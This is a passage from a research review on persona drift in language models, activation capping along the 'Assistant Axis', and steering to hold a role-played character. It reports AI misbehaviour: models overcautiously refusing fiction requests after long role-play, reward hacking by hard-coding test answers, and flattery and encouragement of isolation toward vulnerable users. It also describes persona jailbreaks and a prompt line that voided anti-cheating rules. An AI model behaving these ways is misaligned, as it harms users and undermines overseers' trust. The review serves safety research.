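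The simulated users may have made the drift look larger than it would be with real people. Their instructions gave the purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior", and they had to keep the conversation going even after it had reached a natural end. A human read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but this check does not show how often real users push a model in this way.

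The philosophy result may matter for emulating an alignment researcher, whose work includes questions about the nature of AI systems. A model might discuss a proof in character for an hour and then become less stable when the conversation turns to whether language models have experiences. This is a guess, since the models in this experiment were playing the assistant rather than a researcher.

### Does drift accumulate?

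The falling curves for therapy and philosophy suggest that each turn makes the model drift a little further. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the research that such conversations made models "steadily drift away". But a regression in the same study suggests something different.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then tested how well a message's embedding predicts the model's position on the axis in its next reply, and how well it predicts the change in position since the previous reply. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change (R² of 0.10).

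Two simple models of drift help to interpret these numbers. Let $p_t$ be the model's position in its reply at turn $t$ and $m_t$ the user message just before it. If drift accumulates, each message adds a step to wherever the model already was:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + g(m_t)$$

If the model mostly reacts to the latest message, its previous position drops out:

$$p_t = f(m_t)$$

If drift accumulated, the message should predict the change in position well and the position itself less well, because the position also includes all the earlier steps. The regression results were the opposite. The reactive model also explains why the change is hard to predict. Successive messages in a therapy conversation are similar, so $f(m_t)$ stays about the same and the change is mostly noise. If the reactive model is right, the average curve falls because the user's messages become more intense, and a plain technical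 question should move the language model back toward the Assistant end of the axis.

In one of the study's examples, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After more practical questions, the projection was back in the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but it now refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The earlier turns still had some influence, since the return took several questions and Qwen complied in the other half of the reruns.

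The regression results are also compatible with an effect of conversation history on the model's position. Lu and colleagues point out that what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. Neither regression included the model's previous position as a predictor, so they do not measure how much it adds. The regressions may also predict position partly just by distinguishing coding messages from therapy messages.

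In the coding-session experiment by Ding and colleagues, most models answered the same question differently after a real session than after filler text. The kind of material in the context seems to matter more than its length, which had surprisingly little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after a single step of one session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted between steps 5 and 25, and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift after 1,500 steps. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. A shuffled or unrelated session had about the same effect as the real one.

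The size of these shifts is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues had five language models score the replies of Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, so even its direction depended on which model did the scoring. The result for Qwen 3 32B was much clearer, with an average shift of 0.47 points and the same direction in all 57 sessions. The Assistant Axis study found that the same model stayed stable in coding conversations, but it measured something different. It projected the model's replies onto the axis while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked the model personal questions afterwards.

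These results are a problem for any plan that relies on counting turns. An operator who restarts an emulated researcher every fifty exchanges may still see it drift out of character on the second, if the user asks whether it is really that person. It makes more sense to check the character at every reply, especially after a change of subject.

### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection on the axis predicts harmful behavior. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns at different positions on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests separately, such as a request for ransomware strategies. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

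A correlation of this size means that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies near the assistant end, but farther from that end, whether harm followed depended on the role. Angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection is therefore a reason for an operator to look more closely at a reply, but not proof that something is wrong. When the model is emulating a person, the operator wants some distance from the assistant.

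### Later tests of the axis

The best evidence that the axis is reproducible comes from Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They re-extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B with a random sample of only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. The exact choice of roles therefore matters little, at least among roles from the original list.

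They then translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and extracted an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the Swahili figure, because the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the less its axis resembled the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large share of the web. A language model did all the translations and no human checked them, which may have added some error in the smaller languages.

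In the same study, Yoo and colleagues measured the default assistant in each language against a threshold that Lu and colleagues had set near the assistant's usual position in English, for use in activation capping. English was above the threshold, and all 30 other languages were below it. By the English measure, a model answering as itself in Swahili wrongly appears to have drifted. Anyone who monitors an emulated researcher in another language would have to calibrate the measure in that language first.

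*Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar axis for a small Gemma model from 40 neutral prompts that a user could plausibly address to either the assistant or a character such as Poppy, a talking dog. The study then strengthened individual features, which are recognisable components of an activation, and measured how far the activation moved along the axis. Any feature that overlaps with the axis will move the activation somewhat, so the study used random features to estimate and subtract this effect. Features that make prose more vivid and literary still pushed the model toward the characters, so the axis may partly measure writing style. If so, an emulation of a researcher with a dry, orderly style could look like the assistant even when it is fully in character.

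The original study also tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many large models use only some of them. None of the three was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering, since the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Lu and colleagues also call the assumption that the assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed". Some of the character may take a nonlinear form, and some may lie in the weights without showing up in the activations.

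An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that a model's projection can return to normal while its behaviour does not. After a coding session, Qwen 3 32B had a lower projection on the published axis than in a fresh chat. They steered the model at layer 32 with enough strength to close 50%, 100% or 150% of this gap. The projection recovered as intended, but the model's answers did not return to the assistant's usual manner, and their score fell by 0.24 points on the 3-point scale as the steering became stronger. The test covered one model and one layer, and nobody checked whether the steering had made the text less fluent, which could have lowered the score.

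## Activation capping

Activation capping is a form of steering that changes an activation only when its projection onto a chosen direction falls below a set minimum. Lu and colleagues developed it to keep a model near its default assistant character without steering it constantly. They had already found that adding the Assistant Axis to a model's activations reduced harmful answers, but Anthropic warns that constant steering of this kind could hurt the model's abilities.

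### The rule

Let $h$ be the activation at one layer, $v$ a unit vector along the Assistant Axis, and $\tau$ the minimum. The rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + v \cdot \max(\tau - \langle h, v \rangle,\ 0)$$

The term $\tau - \langle h, v \rangle$ is how far the projection lies below the minimum, $\tau$. If the term is positive, the rule adds exactly enough of $v$ to raise the projection to $\tau$. If it is zero or negative, the maximum is 0 and the rule leaves $h$ unchanged.

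Suppose the minimum is 5 and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier examples. The activation $(2, 1)$ has a projection of 2, so capping adds $3v$ to raise the projection to 5. The activation $(5, 5)$ has a projection of 7, so capping leaves it unchanged. Adding $3v$ to both activations would also raise the first projection to 5, but would raise the second from 7 to 10.

The name is slightly confusing, because a cap is normally an upper limit and this rule sets a lower one. The rule can also be reversed to set an upper limit, which suits an unwanted trait. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) call the lower limit a "floor" and use "cap" only for the upper one.

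A floor also removes variation among the projections below it. With a floor of 5, projections of 1, 2 and 4 all become 5, whereas adding 3 to each would give 4, 5 and 7 and preserve the differences. This hardly matters if only a few tokens fall below the floor, but if most do, the model loses much of the information it carries along that direction.

### Setting the floor

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues reused the answers they had collected for the role vectors, in which the models spoke either as the default assistant or in a role. They computed the projections of 912,000 samples and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities, and it lay close to the default assistant's average projection.

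That last fact makes sense if the percentiles count down from the assistant end. If they counted up, the assistant's average should be far above the 25th percentile, because the samples were mostly role-play and the assistant sits near the top of the range of roles. An appendix supports the first reading, since it describes the 1st percentile as a stricter setting than the 25th. On that reading, about three quarters of the calibration samples would lie below the floor.

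The floor is therefore high enough that, if the assistant's ordinary projections spread evenly around their average, roughly half of them fall below the floor and capping raises those too. Anthropic describes capping as a "light-touch" method that leaves most behaviour untouched. The individual adjustments in a normal conversation are probably small, but they may not be rare.

A floor can also be set between the values measured during wanted and unwanted output. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this for a direction linked to coherent English. The study measured the cosine similarity between activations and this direction when a model described a concept and when it acted the concept out, then put the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. Unlike the projection, cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the activation.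 Applying this method to an emulated researcher would require samples of the model both in and out of character.

### Capping several layers

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. A likely reason is that each layer adds its own output to the residual stream, which can partly undo a cap applied earlier. If capping raises a projection from 2 to 5 at one layer and the next layer's output lowers it by 2, the projection falls to 3 unless that next layer also has a floor of 5. Each layer has its own version of the axis and its own floor.

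The researchers capped blocks of layers at different depths, moving the block two layers at a time in Qwen and four at a time in Llama. They tested blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen, and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen only at layer 32, which might help to explain why they restored its projection without restoring its manner. Nobody has repeated their experiment with the full block of layers.

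### Harmful answers and benchmark scores

The main test of capping used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. The system prompt told the model to play a character likely to comply, such as a hacker or a tax evader, and the user asked a question in one of 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the three models in the study gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the question without the character. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

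Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama and report that it cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic puts the cut at roughly 50%. Even a 60% cut from the rates above would leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful, many times the rate without a jailbreak.

To see whether capping damaged the models' abilities, the researchers used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Number of problems |
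|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's soft skills. They found no overall loss at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

The comparison between settings adds up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another, and the 171 problems in EQ-Bench count for as much as the 1,400 in MMLU Pro. Small losses are also hard to detect. In a related experiment, just switching to a faster software library lowered the scores by 2% to 3%. The benchmarks consist mostly of short, separate problems, so they provide little evidence about whether capping would harm a long research session.

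The 60% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same measures they used to report its success. They tried many combinations of percentile, width and depth, and the setting that scores best in such a search has usually been partly lucky and would do a little worse on new questions. Kelkar and colleagues reduced this problem in their sycophancy study by tuning on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The best settings for Qwen and Llama used the same percentile and a block of layers in the later part of the model. This similarity is somewhat reassuring, because the settings would probably have differed more if luck had decided the outcome.

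The exact direction also matters. Lu and colleagues repeated the search using the first principal component of persona space instead of the Assistant Axis. Although the two directions are similar, capping along the component was less effective against jailbreaks in both models.

### Replayed conversations

Drift can also happen without a deliberate attack such as a jailbreak, in a conversation that starts innocently. Lu and colleagues examined a few conversations in which a person or another language model played the user and the tested model ended up behaving badly. They replayed the user's messages, word for word, to a capped version of the model.

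In one conversation, the user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Uncapped Qwen gave cautious replies at first but later praised the user as a pioneer, even after the user said their family was worried. In two other conversations, one with Qwen and one with Llama, a distressed user confided in the model. The uncapped models presented themselves as special companions, encouraged the user to withdraw from other people, and failed to respond properly to signs of a crisis.

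The capped models did better in each case. Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and did not reinforce the user's beliefs. Both models remained supportive of the distressed users but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised that the user was in serious distress. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these were the best possible replies. They also replayed the conversation in which a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Capped Qwen was still willing to play the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, so capping at this strength evidently doesn't rule out role-play altogether.

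In the broker conversation, Qwen's projection also stayed in the assistant's normal range. The researchers measured the projection at layer 32, Qwen's middle layer, but capped layers 46 to 53. A later layer cannot alter an earlier one for the same token, so capping could raise the projection at layer 32 only by changing the text that the model wrote and then read as it continued. The higher projection is therefore a sign that the conversation had changed.

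Replaying fixed messages cannot show how the user would have reacted to the capped model. The later messages were replies to encouragement that the capped model never gave, though Lu and colleagues found that this mismatch did not seriously disrupt the flow of the conversations. A real user might have calmed down after a more careful answer, or become annoyed and pushed harder. The replay is a tough test in one respect, because the user keeps escalating no matter what the model writes.

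The replays do not provide a success rate either. Lu and colleagues picked these conversations as examples of harmful drift, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so some might have gone better a second time even without capping. A stronger test would run many live conversations with and without capping and let the user respond to each version. Live conversations would also be a stronger test for an emulated researcher, whose answers would change what a colleague asks next.

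### Floors in other languages

Lu and colleagues set their floors using English text. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default assistant falls below these floors in all 30 other languages, on average across layers 46 to 53. An English floor would therefore raise activations during ordinary replies in those languages, even if the model had not drifted.

The shortfall was generally larger for languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its position on the axis was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. If nearly every token in a language lies below the floor, capping raises them all to the same projection and is no longer selective.

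Yoo and colleagues did not run a capped model in these languages, so the practical damage is unknown. They did test additive steering against a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, which they translated into nine languages and combined with 315 harmful requests in each. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced the share of answers that gave clear, useful help with the request from 51.1% to 22.9%. At that strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis, even though the two can point in quite different directions. This suggests that the English direction is still usable for steering toward the assistant, and that the floor is the bigger problem.

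Setting a new floor may be harder in languages with little web text. Yoo and colleagues measured how far the model's most harmful replies lay from its default position along the English axis. The distance was 8.0% of the typical length of an activation in languages with a lot of web text and 5.7% in those with little. The smaller distance leaves less room for a floor that catches harmful replies without affecting normal ones. The comparison covers only eight languages, two of them with a lot of web text, so the exact figures are uncertain.

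A change of subject can cause similar trouble. When Meek and colleagues took steering directions from coding sessions and applied them to ordinary-language tasks, the projections had a different distribution. They set aside 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings, and raised the floor from at most 16.5 to 40. One floor may not suit an emulated researcher who discusses code, a proof and a colleague's career in a single session.

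### Reasoning models and practical use

Lu and colleagues did not test capping on reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models, so it is unclear how well it works on either. The gap matters for reasoning models because they can drift too. Among the 23 models that Ding and colleagues examined, both the reasoning and the non-reasoning groups included some that drifted strongly and some that hardly drifted.

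Meek and colleagues ran the closest test, using Qwen3.5-27B, a reasoning model, in coding sessions of up to 120 turns. They did not use the Assistant Axis. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass a test, for example by writing the expected answers directly into the program. They gave the model 30 programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, and measured its normal ability on the original versions. Each figure below comes from two attempts per task, or 60 in all.

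The researchers built one direction from the difference between reasoning that moved toward cheating and reasoning that rejected it. They built another from passages in which the model cited a written set of rules against cheating. They steered only at layer 35, on every token of the model's reasoning. The numbers in the first column are the limit or the amount added.

| Method | Cheated on corrupted task | Solved original task |
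|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Upper limit on cheating direction (−4) | 5% | 77% |
| Upper limit on cheating direction (−12) | 0% | 72% |
| Constant push away from cheating (−6) | 0% | 77% |
| Floor on rules direction (+16.5) | 10% | 73% |
| Constant push along rules direction (+8) | 3% | 72% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Setting an upper limit on the activation at a single layer clearly reduced cheating. The solve rates are too uncertain to rank the methods, since the 90% interval for each extends about nine points either way. Meek and colleagues prefer capping to a constant push because it makes smaller, less frequent changes and keeps the result within known bounds, which should in principle make it safer. But the constant push did about as well on both cheating and solve rate.

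Lu and colleagues cap activations with a floor, so the result for floors is less encouraging. The best floor left cheating at 10%, while a constant push along the same direction reduced it to 3%. This may be because a floor has to supply something that is missing, whereas an upper limit only has to cut off an unwanted spike. Meek and colleagues did see the projection jump around shortly before the model cheated. Holding a character in place may be more like supplying something missing, though an experiment on cheating cannot settle that.

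Putting the rules in the prompt worked as well as most of the steering. But most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers added a sentence to the user's message saying that any rule preventing a pass did not apply. They tested this only with the prompt, so it is unclear whether a steered model would have resisted better. Ding and colleagues also found a remedy for drift that needs no access to activations. A one-off anchor largely restored the assistant's manner after long coding sessions, including in closed models such as Claude.

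Capping is still a research tool, and Lu and colleagues describe its use in production as an open challenge. The closest thing to a public release is a demonstration on the interpretability site Neuronpedia (Lu 2026, *Assistant Axis*) that lets visitors chat with the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

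## Why role-played characters slip back into the assistant

Activation capping keeps a model close to its default assistant, but an emulated researcher usually drifts toward that assistant. Anthropic reports that pushing activations toward the assistant end of the axis made models more resistant to role-playing prompts. A floor on that axis could therefore cause the drift that an emulation has to avoid. Whether another form of steering could hold the character depends on why it slips.

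### Fading attention to the prompt

An early explanation is based on attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Each token spreads a total weight of 1 over the text so far. If little of it goes to the system prompt, the character description there has little influence on the next word.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less over the course of 200 eight-round conversations. In each conversation, two copies of the model talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 of these prompts, which set a language, an answer format, a fact to remember or a character. Afterwards they returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and let the model answer again. If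 the prompt said to reply only in French, for example, they asked about visiting London, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be French. The model also gradually took up its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues tracked attention to the prompt in one part of the smaller Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 100-token prompt getting 10% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. Their explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model, is that a language model's own words stay within a narrow region of activation space, while the other speaker's words bring in activations from outside it. On this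 account, the other speaker's text reduces attention to the prompt more than length alone does.

Li and colleagues point out that fading attention and drift occurred together, which does not prove that one caused the other. When they increased the model's attention to its prompt, they got a better balance between stability and performance than with two rival methods, so attention probably plays some part. But fading attention does not explain which way a character drifts once its description loses influence. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models drifted toward their conversation partners, whereas characters in longer sessions tend to drift toward the assistant.

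### Reversion over a hundred rounds

The clearest evidence that role-played characters slip back into the assistant comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), in which seven models played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. In one set of dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, asked the same test questions at each, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a character.

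The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined in both sets, but more in the dialogues made up of requests. On a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward those of the model without a character. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. The models remained coherent but had gone back to their usual manner, sometimes with extra caution. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, described how to stage a massacre for a TV show at the start, but refused after 102 rounds, "even for a fictional TV show".

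Every dialogue fit in the model's context window, so the character description was still available to the model. The gap between interviews and requests also remained after controlling for length, so fading attention cannot easily explain it if attention fades only with length. A likely reason for the gap is that an interview fills the context with examples of the character talking about itself, while a recipe contains few. However, answers to questions about the character's background and expertise got worse at about the same rate in interviews and requests.

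Research consists mostly of tasks, so an emulated researcher would spend its time in task-focused dialogue, where characters are harder to maintain. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect when practical questions made Qwen drop the role of an inside-information broker and return to being an assistant, which they describe as an "Assistant attractor". Larger models stayed in character better in the long dialogues, but even the largest slipped somewhat. All the characters were fictional. A language model did most of the scoring and agreed substantially with a human on 250 ratings.

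Leins and colleagues found that repeating the character description reduced drift by only 35% to 38% in 28-turn conversations. If the prompt's fading influence were the only cause, repeating the description should have solved the problem. The test was not decisive, though, because each repeat applied to a single reply.

The other speaker can also pull a character out of role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* paired models in 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When both sides were copies of one model, their replies ended up in a region typical of that model, even though they were assigned opposing positions. The same happened when both sides had a neutral role. When the models differed, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly toward its own manner, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Two emulated researchers running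 on the same model might therefore come to debate in that model's manner rather than their own.

### A character that is present but too weak

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 ICML study of what causes drift inside the model, describes role-play in three broad steps. The model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. Drift often happens when the character signal is present but too weak to override the default assistant persona. The study strengthened this signal with a small, targeted adjustment as the model wrote, without retraining. This made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

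Suppose that at some point in a reply the character's wording has a score of 2 and the assistant's has a score of 3. Language models turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, so the character's wording has a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3} \approx 0.27$$

If steering adds 2 to the character's score, the probability that the model responds in character rises to about 0.73. Before steering, the model had the same information about the character but usually responded as the assistant. Each assistant-like phrase becomes part of the text the model processes next, so small lapses can accumulate.

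On this account, the character is still in the activations but too weak, so a modest boost from steering may be enough, and the prompt can still provide the details. If fading attention had removed the character from the activations, steering would have to supply all of it.

Story simulations by Zhang and colleagues support the idea of two competing influences. The researchers treat the probability of an action as proportional to how strongly the persona favors it multiplied by how readily the model produces it in any role. Even a confrontation that the persona strongly favors will be rare if the model does not readily produce confrontations. In about one choice in six, the model held back when the persona would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 stories ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which the characters kept their goals and waited.

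The default limited what these characters did from the beginning. The median change in their interview scores was zero for all six models, so they did not drift in the usual sense, and a monitor that checks only for change over time would not have detected this limit.

A model can also keep a character's voice while giving up its opinions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used historical personas who held beliefs now known to be false, and challenged those beliefs. Models with a shallow form of role-play often retracted the belief while still speaking as the persona. After fine-tuning on the persona, they defended such beliefs only 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen 3 8B. An emulated researcher might likewise drop an objection while still sounding like the researcher. The pull away from the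 persona's beliefs was probably stronger in this test than on an open research question, because the model had good evidence against them.

Unusual opinions may be especially hard to preserve. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the backstories of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers. The models were right 27% to 29% of the time with only a prompt, and 38% to 41% of the time after the researchers trained them to retain a compact representation of the person through a simulated dialogue. The researchers argue that models otherwise fall back on generic answers, for example by assuming that a climate activist must oppose nuclear energy. The prompted models scored low before any long conversation, so their scores are better evidence of a pull toward typical views than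 of gradual forgetting.

### The assistant inside the role

Post-training may explain why models default so strongly to the assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports the view that post-training keeps the many characters a model learned from its training text but shifts weight toward the assistant. A model prompted to play another character may therefore build it partly from the assistant.

*The Assistant in Disguise*, a post that accompanies *Many Are My Names*, tested two small models while they answered as themselves, played one of four characters, or wrote a story about characters. It looked for features that give a speaker the assistant's habits or nature, such as offering help or mentioning that it is an AI. In Gemma, these features were active in an average of 83% of samples when the model answered as itself, 51% when it played a character, and 2% when it wrote a story. In Llama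 3.1 8B, the figures were 74%, 56% and 0.03%.

A character in a role-play shares much more with the assistant than a character in a story does. A character might therefore last longer if the model is asked to write a story about the researcher instead of being told to be the researcher. The study did not test this, and a story may contain less careful reasoning than a direct answer.

The same study found four features in an early layer of Gemma that, when strengthened individually, can completely replace the character with the assistant. The assistant might then explain how to play the character, for example. Three of the features worked even after the role-play had started, as long as the steering covered a new user message. The proposed explanation is that these features signal a change of task, so the model stops building the character, leaving the assistant. This fits well with the faster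 reversion in dialogues full of separate requests, but nobody has checked whether the features activate without steering in such dialogues.

An emulated researcher may be harder to keep separate from the assistant than a more colourful character, such as a talking dog. A researcher who explains things clearly probably resembles Jane, a teacher, more than the dog, and Jane was the closest of the four characters to the assistant in style. One feature linked to vivid, immersive writing was active in only 45% of Jane's samples, but in at least 97.5% of samples for each of the other three.

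### Fifty roles near the assistant

If the assistant persona is too strong, steering the model away from it should help. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, including researcher, lawyer and debugger. Without steering, models typically took on these roles but still called themselves AI, for example by offering legal help as a language model.

The researchers combined each role with four system prompts and five questions about identity, such as "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations in total. Another language model judged whether each answer came from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice.

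Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on the role fully, but the resulting characters differed. Qwen was the most likely to claim a human life, such as that of an economist from São Paulo. Gemma seldom did so and tended to use software-like or other nonhuman names. Llama was the most likely to stop being the assistant, and its new characters were about evenly split between human and nonhuman.

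Stronger steering produced theatrical, mystical prose. Unsteered Gemma, playing a statistician, agreed that it was a large language model. After steering, it called itself a devotee of "the statistical gospel" and wrote about the bitter taste of a Type II error, a failure to detect a real effect. It still used the vocabulary of the job, but it didn't sound like a statistician most people would trust with their analysis.

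The prompts in this experiment named only an occupation, so the models had no correct biography to give. A detailed description of a real researcher would give a model facts to draw on. But steering along the Assistant Axis cannot supply those facts, since the axis measures only distance from the assistant.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, with the average role at $(0, 0)$, the assistant at $(6, 0)$, the intended researcher at $(3, 4)$ and a rival researcher at $(3, -4)$. The Assistant Axis runs along the first number. Moving 3 units along it from the assistant toward the average role leads to $(3, 0)$, which is 4 units from both researchers. Both researchers have the same projection on the axis, so steering along it from the assistant leaves the activation equally far from both, whatever the coefficient.

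### A cap for a target character

One could instead use the direction from the default assistant to the intended character. If $\bar{h}^{\text{role}}$ is the average activation in the role and $\bar{h}^{\text{default}}$ is the average for the assistant, the unit vector is

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}^{\text{role}} - \bar{h}^{\text{default}}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{\text{role}} - \bar{h}^{\text{default}} \rVert}$$

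In the example, the difference between the intended researcher and the assistant is $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The projections on $r$ are $-3.6$ for the assistant, $1.4$ for the intended researcher, and $-5.0$ for the rival, so this direction does separate the two researchers.

A cap could then keep the projection between a minimum and a maximum:

$$h \leftarrow h + r\left(\min\big(\max(\langle h, r \rangle, \tau_{\min}),\ \tau_{\max}\big) - \langle h, r \rangle\right)$$

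A minimum activation along the character's direction would stop the model from slipping back toward the assistant, and a maximum would stop it from exaggerating the character. Using both limits is an idea extrapolated from Lu and colleagues' method, and no published study appears to have tested it.

With limits of 0.4 and 2.4, an activation that has slipped to $(5, 1)$ has a projection of $-2.2$. The cap adds $2.6r$ and moves it to $(3.44, 3.08)$, close to the intended researcher. An activation at $(1, 6)$ has a projection of 4.2, so the cap subtracts $1.8r$ and moves it to $(2.08, 4.56)$. The cap doesn't change an activation whose projection is already between the limits.

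The cap still controls only one direction. The point $(7, 7)$ has the same projection as the intended researcher, 1.4, but is 5 units away, so a character there would satisfy the cap and could be a different person. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a character can differ from the intended one in far more ways without changing this projection. Keeping one character stable would therefore probably take limits on several directions, along with a prompt that supplies facts and opinions.

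The limits might also be hard to set. An operator could collect replies that are clearly in character and choose limits that contain most of their projections. But a researcher character's average projection is close to the assistant's, and projections vary from token to token. If that variation is larger than the distance between the two averages, limits wide enough for the character will also contain many of the assistant's projections. Narrower limits would correct tokens that were fine. A constant push along the same direction may work better than limits, as it did against a floor in the earlier experiment on cheating.

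A cap based on the "fully" role-playing vector might encourage the model to deny being an AI. The "somewhat" role-playing vector could be the better target for an emulated researcher, because the aim is to get the person's judgment without deceiving anyone about who is speaking.

### Steering a role as the model writes

The nearest published method steers toward a role but varies the strength of the push. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Lens of Character*, built it for models that play characters while answering questions about images. They subtract average activations under neutral prompts from those under role-playing prompts to get a direction $v_r$. While the model writes, they add $\alpha_t v_r$ at each step $t$, with

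$$\alpha_t = \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\omega_t}{\tau_{\text{vis}}}\right)$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the share of attention that goes to the image, $\lambda$ is the maximum steering strength, and $\tau_{\text{vis}}$ is the share at which steering stops. If $\lambda = 2$ and $\tau_{\text{vis}} = 0.5$, the strength is 1.6 when a tenth of the attention is on the image, 1 when a quarter is, and 0 when half or more is. Steering is strong when the model relies on its own words and weak when it attends to the image, because constant steering can make it describe things that are not in the picture.

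The full system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 1.097 to 1.173, where 1 means the answers score as well as the reference answers. Its personality consistency score rose from 1.180 to 1.248, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 1.109. Besides steering, the system discards parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the character and modifies the rest, so we can't tell from these gains how much the steering contributed. The benchmark measures answers about images, not whether the model stays in character over a long session.

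A similar rule might suit an emulated researcher who reads papers: steering could be weaker when the task is to work out what an experiment found and stronger when the task is to judge whether it was worth doing. The dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues would be a good test of this rule or of a two-sided cap, because they run past 100 rounds and include the ordinary requests that make models lose character fastest. The test would have to score resemblance to the intended person separately from distance to the assistant. Otherwise, a model that had switched to a different invented character, such as an economist from São Paulo, would count as a success.

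## Correcting only the tokens that stray

If a character slips for one sentence, only that sentence needs correcting. Activation capping works this way, but Lu and colleagues tested it over several turns only by replaying a few conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares constant steering with two selective rules in live conversations of five and ten turns. It tests honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B.

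The study used a system prompt to make each model misbehave, by telling it to hide its mistakes or to be cold toward a distressed user, and then tried to restore the suppressed trait by steering. That prompt works against the trait for the whole conversation, whereas an emulated researcher's prompt supports the character but loses influence. The study therefore tests whether steering can hold a trait under steady pressure, and tests drift only indirectly.

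### Three rules

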